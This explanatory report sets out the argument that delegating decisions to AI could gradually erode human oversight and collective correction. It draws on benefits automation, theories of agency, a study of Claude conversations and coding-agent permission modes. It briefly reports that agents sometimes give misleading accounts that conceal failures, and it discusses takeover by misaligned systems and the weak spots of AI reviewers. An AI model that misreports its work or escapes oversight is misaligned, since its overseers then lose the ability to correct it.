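# How Autonomous AI Could Erode Human Agency, and Why Resilience May Not Keep Pace

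## The argument and its premises

Gradual loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed process by which societies could lose the power to steer their own affairs without any machine seizing it. In this account, people and institutions hand over to AI systems consequential decisions, those that seriously affect people's lives, rights or safety, or an institution's direction. These systems act faster than anyone can review, and eventually societies can no longer notice and undo the systems' mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest statements of the idea and covers the economy, culture and the state, though parts of the idea go back to older work on aircraft automation and autonomous weapons.

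Unemployment appeals in Nevada offer a small, concrete case. A person who appeals a decision on their benefits gets a hearing, and then a state employee acting as a referee writes a ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment department, DETR, planned in 2026 to add a Google-run AI tool to this process. The tool goes through the material from the hearing, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling in about five minutes, which the referee must then approve. Without the tool, a referee needs anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. Checking the tool's work adds ten to thirty minutes, so the new process is slower in the simplest cases unless checking takes less time.

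Nevada's contract with Google requires the AI tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At that rate, one ruling in ten reaches the referee wrong, and the referee has to catch the mistake before it affects the claimant. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed these faults, and that the AI is only a tool and people review everything. Nevada DETR (2025) wrote that the assistant frees referees for critical analysis and difficult points of law. But state senator Skip Daly predicted, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Who is right depends on whether referees still review rulings carefully in their second or third year with the tool, after nearly every ruling they have opened has turned out fine.

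### AI agents and the loop

The Nevada tool stops once it has written a ruling. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which produce a single output for each query. Modern agents typically run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and they use other software as tools. IMDA, a Singapore government agency that has published a governance framework for agents, says they can, for example, update a customer database or make a payment. An agent in a benefits office might ask a claimant for a missing payslip, recalculate the award, change the payment, send the letter and move on to the next file. The agent could therefore stop someone's rent money by mistake,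 whereas a chatbot's mistake would affect the payment only if a person acted on it.

The usual vocabulary for where people stand in such a process comes partly from the military. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop", and the same positions exist in an office:

- A person **in the loop** approves each action, and nothing happens without that approval.
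- A person **on the loop** watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop it.
- With people **out of the loop**, the system acts and nobody approves or watches.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) clarifies the difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop by comparing an approval requirement to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. If the person does nothing, the process stops at a gate but continues with a switch. By this definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine the signing has become, so the Nevada referee is in the loop whether or not she reads the file. The label therefore doesn't indicate how well anyone is checking. Human Rights Watch had already encountered this problem with weapons. It counted some systems with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and cited Jeffrey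 Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons, for the view that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

A person's position can also differ between decisions within a single process. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies benefit claims for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff are in the loop for the outcome of a claim, but the model already influences whose claim comes under suspicion.

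New Zealand has gone furthest of the three. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported that a law passed under urgency in May 2026 allows the Ministry of Social Development to approve an automated system "to make any decision" on benefits, subject to safeguards. The ministry's *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement" and includes stopping a client's benefit among the possible uses. The software is far simpler than an AI agent. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* explains that it applies set criteria where the rules leave no discretion and involves no generative AI. A person will review any decision a client challenges, so human review happens only after the decision, and only if the client objects. Critics worry less about today's software than about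 which decisions will be automated later. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* objects that the ministry itself draws the line between simple and complex decisions, and can rewrite its own standard for automated decisions without asking Parliament.

### The premises

The argument that runs from offices like these to a whole society has five steps.

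1. People and institutions increasingly delegate consequential decisions to AI systems.
2. AI systems act faster, and in greater volume, than people can review.
3. Human oversight therefore tends to become nominal.
4. Collective correction, the ways a society finds and undoes its mistakes, depends on people who notice a problem, understand it, object to it and have leverage over those responsible. Delegation reduces all four.
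5. Resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt, grows too slowly to make up the loss.

**Conclusion:** societies could lose control of their own affairs with no single moment at which they lose it, and perhaps for good.

**Value premise:** losing effective influence, the power to change an outcome in practice, is bad even if the outcomes are good.

In premise 1, delegating means giving a decision to another party while keeping at least formal authority over it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a shift from AI that supplies analysis for a person to decide on to agents that make most routine decisions, while people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. People delegate for ordinary reasons, without setting out to give up control. Scott Simpson, who introduced the New Zealand bill, told Parliament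 that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year and that its staff spend too much time on administration. Officials defending the change a few weeks later called it a "no-brainer", as reported in Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

Premise 2 concerns the gap between how fast AI systems act and how fast people can detect, understand and reverse what they do. Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent's user faces many intermediate steps, such as plans, tool choices and exchanges with other components, which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds the case of several agents and subagents interacting, and points out that a rollback may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible. Volume matters as much as speed. A clerk can check one letter that a machine wrote in a second, but has to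 choose which ones to open when there are ten thousand.

Premise 3 follows fairly simply from there. People who must approve a long run of requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Organisations may also reduce checking on purpose, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". People then have authority only on paper. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a worse variant, the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation places a human expert in the chain merely to absorb the liability when something goes wrong. The Nevada referee would be in that position if her caseload left no time to read the files but her signature still made her answerable for the result.

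Premise 4 concerns the people besides the single overseer who might correct a mistake. Suppose a benefits agency starts cutting off people who are entitled to payment. If caseworkers handle the files, some will see the same error recur and know the rules well enough to explain it. They can complain to a manager, a union or a newspaper, and management has to take some account of them because the payments do not go out unless they come to work. If the agency has handed the files to software, fewer people see the cases or still know the rules, and management has less to fear from those who object. Human Rights Watch made the same point about soldiers' leverage, arguing that a dictator with robotic weapons could attack his own people without fearing that the troops would turn on him.

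Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to state what premise 5 compares. In Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the "capability–control gap" at time *t* is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. The formula is shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed unit, and a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate: existing safeguards may have margin to spare. Sienicki and Sienicki also keep recovery after a catastrophe separate from control beforehand. Premise 5 therefore asserts more than a widening gap. It holds that the capacity to absorb errors and recover from them falls short as well.

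The conclusion's words "perhaps for good" require further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which a transfer of consequential authority erodes human agency (people's ability, alone or together, to form aims, act on them and change course). People then lose any realistic means of restoring it, and only then is their disempowerment permanent. Each step needs its own support. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A society could therefore meet many of the premises and still recover its agency.

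The value premise covers the case in which nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose the Nevada tool became more accurate than any referee, and nobody in the state could alter its rulings any longer. Claimants would get better decisions, but on the value premise, Nevadans would still have lost something. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that a shift of economic control to AI would be an enormous loss even if living standards held up. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours leaves the question open in *Gradual disempowerment*. It allows that some versions of disempowerment might look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or that humanity might one day choose to cede the future to successors it thought worthy. It is worried about an unintended handover that few people would endorse.

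### The contrast with a sudden takeover

Much of the writing on AI risk has dealt with a different danger, takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In this scenario, the system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, then abruptly escapes human control. One system is responsible, and control is lost at a particular moment, even if people recognise it too late.

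Official definitions of "loss of control" vary in how well they fit the gradual case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which could include a slow process. But the report classes loss of control as a malfunction and risks to human autonomy as systemic, while the gradual argument connects the two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists are mostly traits of the model, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. By that definition, a benefits agency that had delegated its work to AI for years might still be in control, because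 its staff could switch the software off at any time, even though nobody would then know how to pay the claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to the gradual case because it includes systemic loss of control among the risks that researchers have begun to describe. It also notes that people could cause a loss of control deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

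On the gradual path, every step can look like a success to the people who take it. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm that profits because its AI outtrades human rivals, and its competitors copy it. Problems appear later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, or when officials do not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. The AI systems follow instructions throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend, which would remove the main cause of a takeover, would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

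Hostile or deceptive aims would still make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. Even an attentive overseer might miss such a report, and one who has slipped into routine approval has very little chance of catching it. The conditions in premises 3 and 4 would therefore also help a system that was trying to escape control.

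### What kind of claim each premise is

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can count the decisions that institutions delegate, measure how fast machines and reviewers work, and record how often overseers change an outcome or catch a planted error. Premise 1 is also a forecast if "increasingly" means the trend will continue. Premise 3 can hold even when reviewers have enough time, because a referee with a whole afternoon for each appeal can still stop reading.

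Premise 4 is partly an empirical claim about how societies have corrected their mistakes so far. The rest is largely a forecast, because no society has yet delegated enough to show what happens when all four conditions weaken together. Premise 5 is a forecast about relative speeds over years or decades. The conclusion depends heavily on it, because societies could recover from many bad delegations if resilience kept pace.

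The value premise is a judgement that measurement cannot settle. People who reject it can still fear the conclusion because they think irreversible errors will eventually hurt people, but only those who accept it have reason to object even when the machines decide well.

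## What human agency is and when delegation reduces it

Under the value premise, losing influence is bad in itself, so it matters what people would lose. Human agency includes forming aims, acting on them, and being able to change course. Delegation mostly threatens the ability to change course, because someone who delegates a decision has usually already formed an aim and is acting on it by delegating.

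Individual agency belongs to one person, such as a woman who can appeal a failed unemployment claim, look for work elsewhere or let the matter drop. Collective agency belongs to people who act through a group or an institution, as when voters in her state elect legislators who change the rules on benefits. More of one does not always mean more of the other. If every driver in a town follows a navigation app, each can turn it off, but the residents together may have no way to keep through traffic out of a street with a school. Conversely, a town that votes to close its centre to cars exercises collective agency by removing an individual choice.

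Sienicki and Sienicki set a fairly modest standard for agency over AI. People must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems work, but they need not supervise every action or understand every part of an infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify who holds this influence. This is a large gap, because a country where one ministry held all of it might still count as under human control.

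### Welfare, authority and doing things oneself

Agency differs from welfare, which is how well people's lives go. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that no reward can make up for losing autonomy, using the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were content and so didn't need freedom. In response, Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are unhappiest, and concludes that people deprived of freedom cannot truly be happy. This is a good answer to the slaveholders, but it doesn't show that agency matters apart from welfare. If captivity is bad because captives are always unhappy, the argument doesn't apply to people who lose their influence and really are content.

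Formal authority is also different from effective influence. A constitutional monarch who signs every law that parliament passes, and would cause a crisis by refusing, has the authority to block a law but almost no effective influence over it. An adviser who writes a minister's briefings may have a lot of influence over the minister's decisions but no formal authority to make them.

Agency also does not require people to do everything themselves. A train passenger gives up steering but can reach more places. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, make this point about AI that supports professional decisions. They divide autonomy into competence, the abilities a person needs to decide well, and authenticity, which means that the values behind the decision are the person's own. Depending on technology often reduces people's autonomy in one task but increases their autonomy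 in pursuing larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues therefore regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious than losing the ability to write code or do mental arithmetic.

### The kind master

A better argument for separating agency from welfare comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary exponent, defines freedom as non-domination, by which he means that a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. Republicans grant that these slaves are better off than those of an abusive master, but hold that they are no freer, because their master could start whipping them at any time. Likewise,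 a slave who avoids punishment by learning to read his master's moods improves his life but gains no freedom.

The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. In the magazine Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained even after the repeal because they still lived under what Pettit called "a kindly boss".

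Whether power counts as domination depends on what makes it arbitrary. On one account, power is not arbitrary if rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably control it. On a more democratic account, which the value premise requires, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. AI could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Suppose software decided benefit claims strictly by published rules, but no legislature could amend those rules any longer. Claimants might be free from domination on the first account, but they would not be on the democratic one.

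Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. They would say that a kind master troubles us only because he might turn cruel. Pettit replies that people can get security in more than one way, and that republicans want to reduce the master's power, while others would settle for improving his character. AI developers face a similar choice between training a system to have good aims, which resembles improving the master's character, and keeping the power to overrule it, which resembles reducing his power.

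### Algocracy

Pettit's theory is about people who have power over other people. It applies readily to a ministry or company that uses an AI system to control others, but less readily where nobody in particular is in charge. The philosopher John Danaher addresses that situation in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of governance in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate public decision-making must allow participation and understanding, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

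Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know what the system is for, and it wastes less than having people arrange the goods by category. But nobody could find the goods for an order without software to plot the route.

Danaher thinks that knowing roughly what an algorithm is for, as the warehouse workers do, is too little when the state can punish people based on its result, as in a tax investigation. Citizens must then be able to examine the factors the system relies on. He sees three obstacles to building systems that allow this: companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning programs produce rules that their own programmers can't always explain, and each new algorithm interacts with many others that different teams have written.

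Danaher's argument is weakest where it compares algorithms with the human bureaucracies they replace. Few citizens could ever have explained how their tax office chose whom to audit, and officials don't always know their own reasons. But courts and journalists can question officials, and officials can refuse to go along. So the argument probably depends more on participation than on comprehension.

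### Four delegations

Pettit's and Danaher's concerns suggest three tests for a delegation: whether people can revoke it, whether they or others acting for them can judge its results, and whether people who take the decision back still have another way to make it. A delegation that fails these tests erodes agency, even if it works well at the time. If it passes all three, it is benign and may well increase what people can do.

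A patient under anaesthetic can't stop the operation, and couldn't assess the surgeon's technique if she were awake. But beforehand she could have refused or gone to someone else, and afterwards other doctors can examine the work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, see a potential for disempowerment in any relationship between doctor and patient, because the doctor controls access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about her own health. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on the doctor acting in what the patient considers her own best interest, which is one reason medical institutions train doctors in ethics. These arrangements make it benign to trust the surgeon, even without any control during the operation.

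A legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates gives up that decision for years at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the US Congress and the Federal Reserve as an example of delegated discretion that does not reduce freedom, as long as the bank remains answerable to publicly understood goals and methods. Inflation figures show how the bank is doing, the legislature can change the law, and outside economists know how to do the bank's work.

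People may even want a delegation to be slow to revoke. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob controls her access to the alcohol, but on terms that she set. So a delegation that is slow to revoke can still be benign, provided that people chose the delay and that little irreversible damage can build up in the meantime.

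A coder who no longer writes code by hand has lost a skill. Buijsman and colleagues think this may not be a problem if she and her AI assistant together produce better code than she once did alone. Sharma and colleagues say much the same of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss is more serious if the coder can no longer tell whether a program does what she asked for, because she then can't judge the results. It is more serious still if nobody else can tell either. One person can safely forget a skill that others keep, but if the whole profession forgets it, there is no alternative to relying on AI.

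How often a government follows an AI system's advice is very weak evidence of whether it has kept its agency. If the advice is nearly always good, a government with excellent judgement might follow it 99 times in 100, and so might a government that had stopped thinking. They differ in whether ministers who wanted another policy would have analysts able to work it out and departments able to carry it out. Legal definitions of an automated decision that depend on how "substantial" the human involvement was face the same difficulty.

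Ministers would also need to know which piece of advice to reject. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most AI systems lack the warning signs that tell people when to stop trusting other tools. Damage to a shovel is visible, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has spoiled an MRI image. An AI system can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence, so ministers may see no difference between one bad recommendation and ninety-nine good ones.

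### When influence is gone for good

A society could fail all three tests this year and pass them again ten years later. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of regaining it.

They keep the two conditions apart with two quantities. H_agency(t), on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time *t*. Q_agency is the probability that people keep their agency or regain it, given some hazardous process F, so that

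P(permanent loss of agency | F) = 1 − Q_agency.

A country under a dictator might have a low H but a high Q if its opposition is well organised. The reverse might be true of a country whose voters can still change anything, but which is scrapping its last alternative to a single AI system. Nobody has measured either quantity, and even a very low Q would only be an estimate of danger, not proof that the loss had occurred.

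Krook believes that the decline of autonomy has a tipping point. In his account, AI systems that always act in humanity's best interests outperform people at one kind of decision after another, until it no longer makes sense to rely on human judgement. People must then choose between deciding for themselves, with worse results, and submitting to the machines, while institutions come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court takes away a person's right to run their own affairs and gives it to a guardian. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under one from 2008 to 2021.

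This tipping point is hard to reconcile with Krook's assumption that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. If that is true, it always makes sense to keep deciding for oneself, however good the machine's advice is. People would pass the tipping point only if they undervalued their autonomy, or if employers and officials stopped accepting human decisions. Krook predicts such institutional pressure but gives little evidence for it. There may also be no single tipping point, since people delegate some decisions much more readily than others. In a survey he cites, people would rely on a chatbot for advice about tax or traffic law but not about divorce.

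The Spears case is in some ways encouraging. She got out after thirteen years because a court had the power to end the arrangement. A conservatorship over all of humanity would be permanent only if nothing comparable to that court remained.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Most of this is theory. Sharma and colleagues ran the first large-scale study of whether people give up agency when they talk to an AI assistant. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

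The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, although that is a fairly lenient standard with only four levels.

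In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential as odds. The last column below covers conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted or acted on the distortion.

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
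| Value judgement | A user relies on Claude alone for moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Users mostly initiated this themselves by asking Claude what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and they usually accepted the answer.

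The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. People can recognise a message that doesn't sound like them, but they can't detect a false belief in the same way because it feels the same as a true one. The most satisfied users may therefore be the most misled, which matters for the test of whether people can judge a delegation's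 results.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possible reason is a change in who leaves ratings.

The study can't show whether society is losing control of its affairs. It covers one company's consumer product and looks at each conversation separately, so the researchers could not follow a person over months, or an agency or firm that delegates its work. Their definition also leaves out the kind of influence that matters most to the gradual disempowerment argument. By their standard, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it is situationally empowered. A whole population could meet that standard and have no say in how its country is run. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment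 could happen with or without much of the distortion they measured, so neither low nor high rates of distortion would settle whether it is happening.

### When human control makes people worse off

The most serious objection to the value premise is that people often decide badly, and others are harmed as a result. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a well-known example in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). When judges in New York City decide whether to jail defendants before trial, they are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict that risk, then simulated what would have happened if the city had used its predictions. In the simulation, the city could have jailed the same number of people and had less crime, or jailed considerably fewer people with no increase in crime. Nobody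 could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers tried to estimate this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

The study complicates the value premise because the judge, not the defendant, holds the human control at issue. A defendant has no more say over a judge's hunch than over an algorithm's score, and a defendant who goes home can keep a job and look after a family. Better predictions could therefore increase the agency of the people whose lives are most affected. Danaher discusses a related argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that automation can protect minorities from officials' biases, and that privileged people may prefer human officials because those biases favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he agrees that algorithms already predict better than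 human experts in some fields. Automation can also outperform people at driving. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

Defenders of the value premise can accept these results and ask who would be able to change the system. The bail algorithm learned from one city's past cases. If policing changed, or voters came to care more about keeping defendants in work, someone would have to notice that the old predictions no longer served their purpose, and have the power to replace them. Good outcomes under a system that nobody can change last only while the system suits the circumstances. This reply appeals to welfare, so it should also persuade people who see no value in agency for its own sake, but it would be weaker against a system that adapted well to every change. The only remaining objection would then be Pettit's,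 that people are still subject to a master even if the master is perfectly benevolent.

People can have a better bail system without accepting such a master. A legislature could adopt the algorithm, publish how it works, keep judges deciding cases in some courts for comparison, and repeal it if the results were poor. That would pass all three tests, even though the algorithm would decide most cases. The conflict is harder to avoid where keeping an alternative leads to deaths, as it might if a country kept human drivers on the road to avoid depending on software. Krook's view that nothing compensates for lost autonomy would, taken literally, justify any number of those deaths. Danaher's position is easier to defend. He treats the loss of participation and comprehension as a real harm that people have to weigh against better and fairer results.

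## How delegation builds up and becomes hard to reverse

A legislature might adopt a bail algorithm but keep some courts free of it. Ten years later, it may have closed those courts to save money, and most of the judges who could assess a defendant without the algorithm's score may have retired. The legislature could still repeal the algorithm, but it would have little to replace it with. This can happen without anyone intending it, through a series of decisions that each make sense to the people making them.

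### From a cheaper draft to an AI auditor

Suppose an insurer's staff take an hour to settle a claim. The company tries an AI system that drafts a decision in a minute, and an employee then spends fifteen minutes checking it. On average the drafts are as good as the staff's own decisions, so the company keeps the system and lowers its prices. The system may still handle a few unusual kinds of claim very badly, but those mistakes take longer to notice than the savings. Rival insurers see the lower prices and buy similar systems.

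Checking now accounts for nearly all the labour in a claim, so a manager looking for further savings will start there. The case for cutting it gets stronger as the system improves. If reviewers catch every error, the company pays for two and a half hours of checking per error found when one draft in ten is wrong, and twenty-five hours when one in a hundred is wrong. A manager could reasonably decide to have staff check only large or unusual claims. But the remaining errors may be the most harmful or the hardest to recognise, so the average error could get worse as errors get rarer.

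The company still wants some check on the other claims, and the cheapest is a second AI system. Makers of coding agents already use one. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an AI reviewer vets the actions instead, the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the reasons: users had approved 97% of permission requests, and auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Cursor, which makes a rival tool, also uses an AI reviewer for actions that need judgement. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt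 the user.

Most permission requests are probably for safe commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If many users were clicking yes out of habit, they weren't much of a safeguard, and an AI reviewer that matches them meets a fairly low standard. It may also share blind spots with the agent it reviews, especially if the same company trained both. Users who no longer see the requests have fewer chances to learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

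### Why competing firms drop reviews they would rather keep

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. This can happen even if every manager thinks review is worth its cost. Suppose two insurers, A and B, each make a profit of $10 million a year while both have staff review the AI's decisions. A firm that drops review saves $2 million in wages but loses $5 million through errors, such as overpaid claims and lawsuits. It also settles claims faster, which wins it customers worth $6 million from its rival if the rival still reviews. Each cell below gives A's profit first, then B's, in millions of dollars a year.

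| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A drops review** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

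Write *s* for the saving in wages, *e* for the cost of errors to the firm, and *b* for the business it can take from a slower rival. Dropping review pays, whatever the rival does, if *e* < *s* + *b*. It leaves both firms worse off if *e* > *s*. The firms are therefore trapped only when

*s* < *e* < *s* + *b*,

which in the example is 2 < 5 < 8. If courts made insurers pay much more for wrongful refusals, *e* could rise above 8 and both firms would keep review. A law that required review from every insurer would also work, and so would customers who preferred an insurer with human reviewers, because *b* would then shrink or even turn negative. A worse case is one where most errors hurt claimants who never sue. Then *e* may be smaller than *s*, and the firms will drop review without regretting it or asking anyone for a rule to stop them.

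These numbers are invented, and real values of *b* are hard to find. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that the gains from less checking can be large. But the difference may exist because keen and productive teams adopted auto mode first. The game also doesn't describe every organisation. Nevada's employment department has no rival that could take its claimants, so any pressure to cut checking would have to come from backlogs and budgets.

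### Training people for work that may disappear

Companies and workers may also prepare for automation before it arrives, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and employers have less reason to teach it. A medical student who expects AI to be reading scans by the time she qualifies may avoid radiology. If enough students do the same, they will create a shortage of radiologists, and hospitals will have to buy the AI even if it turns out worse than expected.

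Employers who stop hiring beginners could cause a similar shortage, and there is some evidence that this is happening. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026. In a staff survey, about one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. The company tripled in size in a year and technical hiring still grew, so the number of juniors hired fell less sharply than their share. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

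Anthropic is an unusual employer, but others describe something similar. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. Fortune (2025) cited Stanford research that found a 13% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Most of this looks like ordinary automation, in which AI already does work that firms used to give to beginners, so it is only indirect evidence that people give up on skills in advance. The long-run effect could still be much the same. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the staff study, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) warns that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually have no seniors. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because a firm that trains beginners bears the cost and its rivals can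 hire them away once they are good. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of the steps Anthropic has taken to protect its staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

### How much people delegate now

Some of the most detailed data on delegation to agents also comes from Anthropic, which sells an AI agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and in other companies' products that run on Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

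Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users have changed how they supervise and have not necessarily stopped supervising. A beginner approves each step and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and intervenes when something goes wrong, which is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The agent, Claude, also helps with oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. It does this more often than people interrupt it, and most often on complex tasks.

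This reading is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't establish it. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, which leave more chances to interrupt. When Claude classified the reasons, it found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Supervision also seems to decrease as work gets harder. In the products built on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

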